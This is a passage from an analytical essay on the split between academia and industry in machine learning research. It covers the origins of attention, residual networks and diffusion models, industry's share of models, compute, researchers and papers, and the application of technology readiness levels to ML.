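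Google did the engineering and the demonstration, at roughly levels 3 to 5, but the principle was much older. In 1986, Hinton's family tree network learned lists of numbers for symbols by predicting the next symbol, and in 2003 Bengio's group in Montreal did the same for ordinary English words. Google added a method simple enough to run on billions of words.

Residual networks have a more contested origin. By 2015 researchers had found that very deep networks did worse than shallower ones, even on the examples they had trained on. A team at Microsoft Research solved this by adding each block's input to its output. If x is the input and F(x) is what the layers in the block compute, the block passes on

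x + F(x)

so the layers need to learn only a correction to x. If no correction is useful, they can make F(x) close to zero and do no harm. Microsoft's network had 152 layers and won the 2015 ImageNet contest.

Liang and colleagues count residual networks as an industrial breakthrough, but *The Quiet Crisis in Computer Science Academia*, a 2026 essay, lists residual connections among the ideas that academic groups proposed. Both views have some support. Several months before Microsoft's paper on residual networks, Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber, at a Swiss research institute, published highway networks, in which adjustable gates decide how much of the input to carry forward. Microsoft simplified the method by removing the gates and showed that it worked at great depth on a hard task. If level 1 is the principle and level 3 the convincing experiment, the institute reached level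 1 and Microsoft reached level 3 less than a year later.

### Attention, from Montreal to ChatGPT

In 2014 the leading neural translation systems used one network to compress a sentence into a single list of numbers and another to write the translation from that list. The list was the same length whether the sentence had 5 words or 50, so the systems translated long sentences badly. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio, working in Montreal, added a method they called attention, which let the second network use every word of the original and give more weight to the ones that mattered for each word it wrote.

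The network gives every source word a score for its relevance to the word it is about to write. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of a word = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all the words

With three source words that score 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The network multiplies the numbers that represent each word by that word's weight, adds the results, and uses the total to choose its next word. Backpropagation adjusts the scoring along with the rest of the network, so nobody has to label which words correspond.

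Researchers in Montreal tested attention on translation between English and French, which was work at roughly level 3. In 2016, two years after the first paper, Google put a neural system with attention into Google Translate, so attention had reached level 9 in one product.

In 2017 a Google team that included an intern from the University of Toronto published the Transformer. Earlier systems read a sentence one word at a time. The Transformer instead used attention between all the words at once, so a GPU could process them in parallel. *The Quiet Crisis in Computer Science Academia* maintains that Google scaled attention but did not invent it. This understates Google's contribution. Replacing sequential reading with attention was a new design, and the large models that followed needed it.

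The Transformer's design did not need a company's resources either. The largest model in "Attention Is All You Need" trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs, and according to the same essay, a well-funded academic laboratory has four to eight. Google did have Dean's group and others working on translation every day, and a product that would benefit. Its lead in computing power became decisive only later, when companies found out how much Transformers improve with size.

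A different company, OpenAI, took the last step. It built its GPT models on the Transformer and launched ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Hinton, OpenAI put a nicer interface on work done at Google and realised, as Google had not, that a fraction of a million examples of human feedback was enough to make a model behave much better. He thinks Google held back its own chatbots to protect its search business, though he stressed that he was guessing. Google had used BERT, a Transformer model, in its search engine since 2019.

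Google published a valuable discovery, and a rival built the most famous product on it, as Arrow would have predicted. In a talk that the venture capital firm Radical Ventures reported in December 2025, Hinton asked Dean whether Google regretted publishing the paper, and Dean said no.

### Diffusion models

Of these methods, diffusion models come closest to following the convention across the whole scale. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley took an idea from physics. Their procedure destroys the structure in a set of data over many small steps and trains a model to reverse them. The trained model can then start from pure noise and produce new data. The researchers also released their code.

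With images, each step mixes in a little random noise:

new image = √(1 − β) × old image + √β × noise

Here β is a small number that sets how much noise to add. In the version that Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel published at Berkeley in 2020, β rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. By the end, less than 1 per cent of the original signal is left. A network learns to predict the noise in a noisy image. To make a picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise in each of 1,000 steps.

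The 2015 paper showed that the procedure worked, at about level 3, but its pictures were unimpressive. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon at Stanford published a closely related method in 2019. *Beyond Equilibrium* (2025) cites both that paper and the 2020 one from Berkeley, which finally produced images that matched those of rival methods. Running a network 1,000 times on every pixel was still slow and expensive.

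In December 2021 a group led by Björn Ommer in Munich published latent diffusion. The method compresses the image, runs the diffusion process on the compressed version and expands the result. The group's best-known model shrinks an image of 512 by 512 pixels from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, a factor of 48. The model became Stable Diffusion, which the start-up Stability AI released in August 2022 after supplying the computing power to train it. OpenAI had released DALL-E 2, another diffusion model, that April.

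The start-up paid for the expensive move from a laboratory method to a full-size system, as Mankins's cost notes would lead one to expect. Companies were also involved before that stage. One of the Munich paper's authors worked at Runway, a start-up that makes video software, Sohl-Dickstein had moved to Google by 2020, and OpenAI published important improvements in 2021. Still, university researchers wrote the papers that established each main idea. Liang and colleagues mention ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney as recent industrial results that seem to overshadow academic research, but that impression is misleading about where the method for image generators came from.

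### Traffic in both directions

Individual histories can be picked to suit an argument, but the National Academies have tried to chart the whole pattern for computing in a series of diagrams, called "tire tracks" because of how they look. The first appeared in 1995 and the latest in 2020. Each field has a red track for university research, a blue one for industrial research and a green one for products, with arrows where an idea, a tool or a person crossed from one track to another. Elizabeth Mynatt, who chaired the 2020 committee, said in the Communications of the ACM article *Federal Funding Supports the Flow of Innovation* that the committee had tracked down more than 800 examples.

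Research and technology have moved in both directions between companies and universities. Companies developed virtual machines in the 1960s so that many people could share one computer. Academics reinvented them in the 1990s, and the new version became a foundation of cloud computing, which companies sell. University researchers built on BERT after Google released it. Nvidia designed its graphics chips for video games, but Hinton found that they ran his programs about 30 times faster. In 2009 he told an audience of a thousand researchers to buy them. He then asked Nvidia for a free one, and it declined. By his account, the company realised only in 2012 that it was selling machines for AI.

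The diagrams are good evidence that such crossings happen but poor evidence of how often, because the committee chose its examples to be representative rather than at random. The National Academies also wanted to dispel the assumption that the computing industry supports itself without government-funded research. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of that research, funded the 2020 edition. A committee with that brief might be expected to stress what universities gave to companies, so its many arrows from companies to universities are more believable.

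Many of these ideas spread as people moved between institutions. LeCun took backpropagation from Toronto to Bell Labs, Krizhevsky and Sutskever took their network to Google, and Sutskever went on to help found OpenAI. The National Academies call the training of students the most common form of technology transfer. Universities therefore contributed even to early-stage work done in companies, though a scale that grades technologies does not record this.

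### How long it took

The table gives the lag from an early paper to use in a product or, where no single product stands out, to wide use by practitioners.

| Method | Early paper | Use | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1986, San Diego and Carnegie Mellon | Cheque reading, 1996; Android speech recognition, 2012 | 10; 26 |
| Convolutional networks | 1989, Bell Labs | Cheque reading, 1996 | 7 |
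| Support vector machines | 1992, Bell Labs | Free software in wide use, about 2000 | About 8 |
| Deep networks for speech | 2009, Toronto | Android, 2012 | 3 |
| Word2vec | 2013, Google | Free code, 2013 | Less than 1 |
| Attention | 2014, Montreal | Google Translate, 2016; ChatGPT, 2022 | 2; 8 |
| Diffusion models | 2015, Stanford and Berkeley | Commercial image generators, 2022 | 7 |
| Residual networks | 2015, Microsoft | Standard in image recognition, about 2017 | About 2 |
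| Transformer | 2017, Google | Google Search, 2019; ChatGPT, 2022 | 2; 5 |

Each figure depends on the starting point. Backpropagation took 26 years to reach the banks, counting from Linnainmaa's thesis, and diffusion took 2 years to reach a product, counting from the 2020 Berkeley paper. Word2vec looks instant only because Google published it at a fairly high level of development, long after Hinton's family-tree experiment.

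The lags appear to shrink over time, and part of the decline is real. Once companies had large data sets, GPUs and staff who knew neural networks, they could use a good result sooner. But the table exaggerates the trend, because a recent idea can appear in it only if it succeeded quickly. A method from 2015 that needed 26 years, as backpropagation did after Linnainmaa's thesis, would reach its first product in 2041, and nobody today would know to list it. The table also omits ideas that failed, because they have no lag to measure.

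The convention described the mature stages fairly well. Companies made every product in the table, and the main exception to the convention is the free software for support vector machines. For the early stages, the convention was about half right. Universities led on backpropagation, deep networks for speech, attention and diffusion. Companies led on support vector machines, word2vec and the Transformer, and arguably on convolutional and residual networks. Nine famous successes are too few to estimate the universities' share reliably, but they are enough to show that early-stage machine learning never happened only in universities.

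## How much machine learning research now sits in companies?

Companies built more than 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025 but wrote well under half of the field's papers. About two-thirds of American AI researchers worked outside universities by 2019, and companies run most of the large data centres. Models, papers, people and compute can each be used to argue that AI research has moved into industry, but how far it appears to have moved varies greatly with the measure.

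### Models

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, covers 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies built 87 of them (91.6 per cent), universities built one, companies and universities jointly built five, and other organisations built two. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together built 42. Tsinghua University in Beijing contributed to four and the University of Illinois to three, mostly through joint projects.

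Until 2014, universities released most of the notable models. Companies' share of the ten largest models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. On 20 standard tests of tasks such as translation and image recognition, companies, alone or with a university, held the record 62 per cent of the time before 2017 and 91 per cent of the time from 2020.

The Stanford list comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation whose staff choose the models by hand. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, a state-of-the-art result, historical significance or over a million monthly users. It also qualifies if it cost more than $1 million to train, or 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Staff can add other models at their discretion. Epoch AI's *AI Models* page gives a different citation threshold of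 1,000.

The tests for users and cost favor companies, because few universities run a service with a million users or spend a million dollars on one training run. The cost threshold also rises with the cost of the most expensive model so far. If that model had cost $500 million, a new one would have to cost $5 million to qualify on cost alone.

Citations take years to build up, so some academic models from 2025 may join the list later. But even ten more would lower the companies' share only to 83 per cent. The figures for the early years are less certain because Epoch's whole database has only 215 models from before 2010, which it found mainly in textbooks and reviews. The universities' early lead therefore depends partly on what textbook authors chose to include.

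The rules also leave out most early-stage research. Epoch lists only trained models, so a purely theoretical paper does not qualify, however influential it is. One of Epoch's examples of an exclusion is a paper that used board games to study how performance changes with scale. Its models were small, it had few citations, and it did not try to set a record.

Selective updating, the doctoral student's hypothetical method, would not qualify either, because it is a way of training models. If a company used it to train a frontier model, Epoch would credit the model to the company. The 91.6 per cent figure is a good measure of who trains and releases prominent models, which is work near the mature end of the scale, but it doesn't reliably show where the ideas in those models came from.

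### Compute

The compute gap was already wide in 2021, when the average image recognition model from a company had 29 times as many parameters as the average academic one. The number of parameters is only a rough measure of compute, and laboratories may choose to train small models. But Canadian records suggest that academics wanted more compute. Their demand for GPUs on the national research computing platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, and in the years before 2023 the platform could meet only about 20 per cent of it.

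Spending was just as lopsided. In 2019 Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone, as much as all non-defence US government agencies allocated to AI in 2021.

Since then, the world's stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold each year. Stanford HAI puts it at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses every chip in terms of Nvidia's H100 GPU. At that rate, the stock would have been about half a million three years earlier. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026), an essay first published in *Nature*, reports that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $650 billion in 2026.

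A comparable total for universities is hard to find, but their papers give some idea of the computing power academics work with. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 5,889 papers accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, that other people adapt to their own purposes. The median paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more.

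These figures are incomplete, since only about one paper in six reported the number of GPUs used. Hao and colleagues also surveyed first authors. For 140 papers, they could compare the survey answer with the published figure. In 46 per cent of cases the authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported, often for experiments left out of the paper. In 15 per cent they had used fewer.

Published research uses a small part of the world's compute, even with a generous allowance for missing experiments. If all 5,889 papers had used the mean of 46 GPUs at the same time, they would have needed about 270,000 chips. That is 1.6 per cent of the world total of 17.1 million, and most of the papers' chips would have been older and slower than an H100. The comparison is rough, because the world total is for a later date and much of it serves customers rather than research.

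Hao and colleagues found no significant difference between universities and companies in the number of GPUs behind a paper. Companies stood out only among the institutions with the most total processing speed. Company researchers seem to use about as much hardware for an ordinary conference paper as academics do, so most of the gap in compute must come from work that companies don't submit to conferences, including the training of their largest models.

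### People

In 2004, 21 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry, and by 2020 almost 70 per cent did. These percentages suggest that universities were losing people, but the numbers behind them are more complicated. Stanford HAI's report also has figures from an annual survey of computer science departments in the United States and Canada:

| Year | New AI PhDs to industry | New AI PhDs to academia | Industry share |
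|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 49% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

The shares also include a few graduates who went into government. Between 2010 and 2022 the number who stayed in academia hardly changed, while the number who joined companies more than tripled. Industry's share rose because companies hired nearly all of the additional graduates. Since 2022 the number joining companies has levelled off and the number staying in academia has nearly doubled, though two years are too few to establish a trend.

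The shift is smaller across computer science as a whole. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed about 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of PhDs working in academia three years after graduating fell from about 61 per cent to 47 per cent, while the share at six large firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5 to 11 per cent. The six firms don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, so the second figure would miss moves to the newer AI companies.

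In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) matched people who had published scientific papers to US Census Bureau payroll records. They followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021, including those who stopped publishing. The share who worked in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019.

The definitions behind that 68 per cent are broad. A person counts as an AI researcher from their first paper onwards if AI is the field they have published in most, so somebody who wrote one paper as a doctoral student and now maintains business software can still count. "Industry" means any employer other than a college, university or similar school, so it includes hospitals, which many older researchers join. The figure is closer to the share of trained AI researchers who work outside universities than to the share of AI research done outside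 them.

The pay figures are less ambiguous. In 2015 dollars, the threshold for the top 1 per cent of researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021. In universities, it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew about fivefold, and the industry figures leave out unexercised share options. Average academic pay in AI fell by 22 per cent after inflation, but Akcigit and colleagues attribute part of that fall to the growing number of doctoral students and part-time teachers in the data.

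Researchers who left for industry ended up earning 63 per cent more than academics who moved to another university. For scientists in general the difference was 23 per cent, which is close to what Stern found for biologists in 2004.

In Aghion and his co-authors' model, a pay premium of 63 per cent would make universities look like better value in AI than in biology. For a university to sustain a project that no company would start, academics would have to choose useful work only about three times in five in AI, compared with four in five in biology. But much of the premium in AI probably reflects companies bidding against each other for scarce people, which the model leaves out.

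Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of AI academics who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2 per cent to 3.4 per cent over the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4 per cent in 2010 to 6.6 per cent in 2021. About 70 per cent of those who left were still in industry five years later.

After 2017, the year of the Transformer paper, young researchers' moves to large, established firms rose by 46 per cent, while their moves to other employers stayed flat. Akcigit and colleagues suggest that such firms had the data and infrastructure to use the Transformer. They count a firm as established if it is at least 20 years old and has at least 1,000 employees. Google, founded in 1998, reached that age in 2018, so part of the rise may come from Google being newly counted as established.

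Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues found in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) that young, highly cited researchers are the most likely to move to industry. According to Schneier on Security, their model draws on nearly seven million papers. In it, researchers who were about five years into their careers and among the most cited were 100 times as likely to move to industry in the following year as ten-year veterans with average citations. This ratio compares two extremes and doesn't show how many people left. For example, if the veteran had one chance in a thousand of leaving, the younger researcher would have one in ten.

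Miserocchi and colleagues tested whether publishing itself leads to job offers. They used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Among 18,000 people submitting for the first time between 2017 and 2020, they compared those whose papers were accepted with similar people whose rejected papers had received similar scores. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six large firms by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. The effect was strongest for students and postdoctoral researchers. For female students, acceptance instead raised the chance of a tenure-track job at a university.

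Universities therefore train many of the companies' researchers, and academic conferences help companies choose among them. Researchers publish much less after moving to companies. Within three years of leaving academia, those followed by Akcigit and colleagues were writing about 65 per cent fewer papers a year, and taking out 530 per cent more patents, than academics who had changed universities. Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who joined the six firms with people who took tenure-track posts, and found a fall of 57 per cent in all papers and 46 per cent in AI papers after five years. Publication counts therefore understate how many researchers companies employ.

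### Papers

Estimates of companies' share of AI papers range from 11.5 per cent to more than 45 per cent. As the table shows, the figure depends heavily on which papers a study covers and how it assigns them to companies.

| Source | Papers covered | How a paper counts as industry | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | AI publications worldwide, 2024 | Authors' institutions, where known | 11.5% |
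| Hao and colleagues | Foundation model papers, eight conferences, 2022 to 2024 | Senior author's first-listed institution | 22% |
| Akcigit and colleagues | AI papers by researchers in US payroll records, about 2020 | Employer outside higher education | 32% |
| Miserocchi and colleagues | Papers at AI conferences | At least one author from industry | Over 45% |

The share of machine learning papers attributed to companies depends on how joint papers are counted. Suppose a doctoral student writes a paper with a company researcher and her professor, who is listed last. Hao and colleagues would assign it to the university because they go by the senior author, usually the last one listed. A count of papers with at least one industry author would include it, but so would an equally valid count of papers with at least one academic author. Industry and academia could therefore each have a majority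 of papers at the same conference. The Transformer paper, which had an intern from the University of Toronto among its authors, could appear in either of these counts.

The measured industry share depends just as much on which venues are counted. Stanford HAI's count covers about 258,000 publications from 2024, including journal articles and book chapters from many institutions with no link to the leading laboratories. Companies publish mainly at a few prestigious conferences, where their share has long been higher. The share of papers at those conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020.

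Hao and colleagues attributed 4,851 foundation model papers to 611 academic institutions, 1,425 to 163 companies, and 239 to hospitals, independent researchers and others. These totals appear to include several hundred papers that were rejected by ICLR or withdrawn, which the team had collected for comparison. Where the conference's records didn't list the senior author's institution, the team used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to find it in the paper. There will be some errors as a result, but hardly enough to overturn academia's lead of more than three to one over companies.

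The average academic institution produced 7.9 papers and the average company 8.7, so universities published more in total mainly because there were nearly four times as many of them. Google and Microsoft each published more than any university.

Academic institutions also produced more of the 100 most cited AI papers than any other sector in every year from 2021 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The number from companies alone fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. Part of that fall may reflect a shift towards joint papers, which are counted separately. Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, more than the total in the industry category. Citations measure attention, so originality needs separate evidence.

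### Most of the papers, almost none of the leading models

Researchers published about 258,000 AI papers in 2024, and Epoch AI lists 95 notable models for 2025, or roughly 2,700 papers for every model. A paper can report a small experiment, a proof or a new data set, and thousands of groups can afford to write one. A notable language model usually needs a large budget and a team of engineers, so only a few dozen organisations make one.

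Academics can also study large models without building them. Developers first pre-train a model on a very large, general data set, then refine it on smaller ones in post-training. Running the finished model is called inference. Of the papers that Hao and colleagues classified, only 13 per cent dealt with pre-training, while 36 per cent dealt with post-training and 49 per cent with inference. Pre-training was the only stage at which research used significantly more GPUs.

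About 85 per cent of the papers therefore concerned stages that begin with an already trained model, often one from a company. The researchers used Meta's Llama family most often. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them. OpenAI's GPT models were also common, but academics can usually use those only through the company's service.

This arrangement lets a laboratory with four GPUs work on models it could not have trained, as long as companies keep releasing weights. It also limits what the laboratory can investigate. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing details such as the size of the training data for several of their largest models. A student could test selective updating on Llama during post-training, but to test it in pre-training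 she would need to train a model from scratch.

Companies also have less reason to publish. Academics need papers for promotion and grants, while a company may prefer to patent its work or keep it secret. Akcigit and colleagues found that between 2001 and about 2020, companies' share of American AI patents rose from 86 to 95 per cent, while their share of papers rose only from 27 to 32 per cent. Over nearly the same period, companies' share of researchers rose by 20 percentage points.

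Dividing each sector's share of papers by its share of researchers gives a rough measure of output per person. In 2001 the average industry researcher wrote about 40 per cent as many papers as the average academic, and by about 2020 this had fallen to 22 per cent. Some of the fall probably comes from people who have stopped doing research but remain in the data. The rest would be research that companies do but don't publish, which can't be measured by counting papers.

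## Do readiness levels fit research on large models?

The readiness scale starts with a principle, moves to an application, and leaves expensive tests until late. Researchers who work on large models often know the application before they have a principle, and they sometimes have to pay for a big training run before they can observe anything. They also return to basic questions after a product is in use. If the levels describe this work badly, there is also less reason to follow the convention of dividing them between universities and companies.

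### Research with a use in view

In *Pasteur's Quadrant*, Stokes (1997) rejected the idea that all research lies on one line between basic and applied. He asked separately whether a researcher seeks fundamental understanding and whether the researcher has a use in mind. As the blog The Roots of Progress explains, a project can have either aim, both or neither.

| | No use in mind | A use in mind |
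|---|---|---|
| Seeks understanding | Niels Bohr's model of the atom | Louis Pasteur's microbiology |
| Does not seek understanding | Stokes gave this quadrant no name | Thomas Edison's inventions |

Nelson had chosen Pasteur's chicken experiments as an example of a discovery that nobody could have planned. Stokes was more interested in the practical problems Pasteur set out to solve, and called such work use-inspired basic research.

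*Donald Stokes' Un-Named Quadrant*, a physics conference abstract from 2026, proposes naming the empty quadrant after Enrico Fermi. Fermi's generation started from existing knowledge of nuclear physics and arrived at a new use for it, the atom bomb. Pasteur went the other way, from the practical work of winemaking to the finding that life does not arise spontaneously. The bomb was plainly built for a use, so the name fits Stokes's grid badly, but the contrast in direction is helpful. The readiness scale describes Fermi's direction, from principle to use, while a good deal of machine learning goes in Pasteur's. For example, the Montreal group that devised attention began with translation systems that did badly on long sentences.

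Nur Ahmed, Neil Thompson and Muntasir Wahed apply Stokes's idea to AI in Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*. They argue that basic and applied research overlap in AI, unlike in most technologies. Their example is the Transformer, which they describe as a product of basic research that companies built into their models almost immediately. They conclude that AI is unlikely to develop a division of labour in which universities do the basic research and companies commercialise it, and they expect companies to have an outsize influence on both.

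The overlap alone cannot support this conclusion. The three authors also write that a division of labour existed in AI for decades, until a few companies with more data, computing power and skilled staff began to erase it. Researchers had uses in mind during those decades too, as the work on handwritten postcodes shows, so the conclusion must depend mostly on the companies' resources. Drug research also has a use in view from the start, yet according to Brookings, life-science companies hired only 30 to 40 per cent of new PhDs during the years when the share in AI rose to almost 70 per cent.

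Still, the economic case for leaving early research to universities is weaker when the research has a visible use. Nelson argued that companies hesitated to pay for basic research because they could not tell which product would benefit. A company that already sells translation can see which product would benefit, so it has a reason to pay for research at levels 1 to 3 itself.

Use-inspired work also swaps the first two levels, since the researchers choose an application before they find the principle. It disrupts the later levels less, because a level records what somebody has shown, whatever their motive. In 2017 Google's team had shown that the Transformer translated well, but nobody had yet shown that it would improve a search engine. Google took two more years to use a Transformer in its search engine.

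### What a first observation costs

According to Mankins's cost notes, levels 1 and 2 are very cheap and level 8 is usually the most expensive. Large models can reverse that order. In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could often do a new task, such as adding two-digit numbers, after a few examples in its prompt. The smaller versions OpenAI trained for comparison were much worse at it. Somebody had to pay for the large model before anyone could see how well this worked. Testing a new feature of a finished model on a few hundred customers costs far less.

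The computing needed to train a model grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, a study from the Chinese company Tencent, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on eight AI chips in about 16 hours, or 128 chip-hours. Their model with 3 billion parameters took 16 chips about three days, or some 1,150 chip-hours, nine times as much. The median paper in Hao and colleagues' sample used four GPUs. On four chips as fast as Tencent's, the smaller run would last 32 hours and the larger one 12 days. A model ten times larger than the second, trained on ten times as much text, would take the four chips more than three years.

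If parameters settled down late in training only in models of that size, the doctoral student who invented selective updating would never have noticed it on her one machine. Only somebody with access to a much larger run could have had the idea.

Mankins's notes partly address this objection. His low figures for levels 1 and 2 leave out the cost of the underlying science. By the same accounting, an observation costs a company almost nothing if it was going to train the model anyway. It is also cheap for academics if the company releases the weights, but they can observe only what is visible in a finished model, and selective updating concerns what happens during training.

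Some effects that seem to need a large model would also be visible in a small one with a finer measurement. Suppose a task demands a ten-digit answer and a model scores only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, scores about 0.1 per cent. One that gets each digit right 90 per cent of the time scores 35 per cent. Counting correct digits would show steady improvement instead of a sudden jump, and researchers could start measuring it in small models. It is an open question how many of the effects that interest companies are like this, and a laboratory with four GPUs cannot easily find out.

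### Small results that do not travel

There is much better documentation of the reverse problem, in which an improvement appears in a small experiment and then vanishes somewhere else. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) investigated why so few of the many published changes to the Transformer had caught on. The team, most of it at Google, rebuilt more than 40 of them in a single codebase and compared each with a standard Transformer of 223 million parameters. They held the training settings fixed and kept either the number of parameters or the amount of arithmetic roughly equal. They measured how well each version predicted unseen web text, and how well it then did at language understanding, summarising, answering questions and translating from English to German.

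Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mainly small adjustments, changes that added parameters or slowed the model down, and ideas that their inventors had developed in the same codebase the team used.

Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 of the methods to check that they had rebuilt them correctly. All six who replied confirmed that the new version was right. To check whether the fixed settings had been unfair, the team tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on the first result, and the best still did worse than the standard model. The team thought the most plausible explanation was that many changes depend on details of the code and tasks their inventors used. Because half of the inventors never answered and the team tuned only one method, a few good ideas may have failed through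 errors in the rebuilt versions or unsuitable settings.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models. They tested 19 changes against an unmodified baseline, using average accuracy on 12 standard tests as the main measure. They also trained the baseline three times from different random starting points to measure how much the score varies by chance. At 1.2 billion parameters, six changes did better than the baseline, six did worse and seven were within that chance variation. After a correction for the lucky result or two expected from 19 comparisons, only two improvements remained. The better one, Softpick, raised average accuracy from 48.3 to 49.2 per cent.

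The other, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues tried three starting points, and each run broke down at about the same stage. They had not tuned the settings for individual methods, so HybridNorm might still work with more tuning. Among the nine changes that finished training at the larger size, those that had helped at 1.2 billion parameters still helped, and those that had hurt still hurt. The ranking of the helpful changes was different, however, so the small experiments were a fair guide to whether a change would help but a poor guide to which would help most.

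The readiness scale fits these findings fairly well. A published improvement in the inventor's own code is at about level 3, and a test among other people's components is at about level 4. Mankins separated these levels because success at one does not guarantee success at the next, and most changes to the Transformer seem to fail at the step from level 3 to level 4. At 128 chip-hours a run, a university laboratory with four similar chips could repeat the whole 1.2-billion-parameter comparison, with one run for each method, in about four weeks.

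Colin Raffel, a co-author of the 2021 study, revisits it in *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry* (2026) and names two exceptions that have lasted. One is the mixture of experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, so the model can have more parameters without doing more arithmetic. The other is SwiGLU, which lets one signal inside a layer control how much of another gets through. The baseline that Zhao and colleagues used includes SwiGLU, so the newer ideas had to improve on a model that already had one of the two exceptions.

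Raffel accepts that methods matter more at some scales than at others. He argues that most researchers and practitioners work with fairly small models, so a method that reliably helps them is useful whether or not it helps at the frontier. He adds that small-scale work sometimes produces methods that scale, because people with tight budgets have to be inventive.

### Mature where, and when?

A weakness of readiness levels that Héder described in 2017 complicates Raffel's point. A method can be mature for small models and unproven for large ones, so it has no single level. Héder argued that a level means almost nothing for an information technology unless the environment and date are specified. Selective updating might be at level 8 for image classifiers on one machine in 2026 and still at level 3 for frontier models. Héder also thought the scale generally suits more physical fields better.

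He found a related difficulty in systems with many parts. One common rule gives the whole system the level of its least mature component. This rule would have rated NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter highly because each part was mature on its own, but the spacecraft was lost because some components used metric units and others imperial ones. A change to the Transformer that works in one codebase and fails in the next is a similar case, since the parts work separately but not together.

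Héder predicted that without the guidelines and outside assessors that NASA and the Pentagon had used, the EU's applicants would be confused by the levels or abuse them to win grants. He also thought the EU had ignored how costs multiply. One of its schemes expected to give €1 million to €2 million to projects going from level 6 to level 9, and he estimated the real cost at more than ten times that. He was writing before many of the EU projects had finished, so he based his case on documents and the history of the scale, without results to compare.

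### A scale for machine learning

Some researchers have tried to supply the missing guidelines for machine learning. Lavin and Renard published a first version in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (2020). Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues from universities, companies and NASA expanded it in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021). Their scale has ten levels, and a technology has to pass a review to leave each one.

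| Level | Work | What the review looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ideas and mathematics | Sound reasoning, possible novelty or use |
| 1 | Small experiments on sample data | Scientific rigour |
| 2 | Proof of principle in simulated conditions | Reproducible support for the earlier claims |
| 3 | Cleaner, better-tested code | Good software practice |
| 4 | Proof of concept on real data | Usefulness in at least one application |
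| 5 | A capability that a larger application can use | Agreement on what the product must do |
| 6 | Development for a particular application | Product-quality code, legal compliance |
| 7 | Integration with existing systems | Data pipelines and tests of critical cases |
| 8 | Final form, under expected conditions | Every requirement, with all parties present |
| 9 | Use, monitoring and improvement | Faults and outdated behaviour, at regular intervals |

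The reviewers change as the technology matures. At level 0 the head of the team, such as a doctoral supervisor, decides alone. Engineers join the review at level 3, and product managers typically join at level 4. Neither version assigns levels to universities or companies, but Lavin and colleagues observe that most projects start above level 0 and that very few machine learning companies do the theoretical research found at that level. They base this on practice and give no figures, but it agrees with the convention about who does the earliest work.

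Level 5 is where researchers typically hand the technology to a product team, and where Lavin and colleagues locate the valley of death. Héder would have kept one team in charge until level 7, so that its undocumented knowledge was not lost. To try to reduce that risk, Lavin and colleagues put researchers and engineers in one working group before the handover, and have every project keep a "card" that records its assumptions, known failures and intended use. Narang's team might have learned from such a card that an improvement worked only in certain code, provided that the inventor knew.

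The scale that Lavin and colleagues describe differs most from NASA's by making returns to earlier levels part of the process. They call these returns switchbacks and describe three kinds. A team may send a component from level 4 back to level 2 because joining it to other parts has exposed a gap in knowledge. Reviewers may send work back, often from level 6 or 7 to level 4, because money or priorities have shifted. The process also prescribes some returns in advance, and any change to a system in use has to go back at least to level 7. A component that goes back must pass all the reviews again on the way up.

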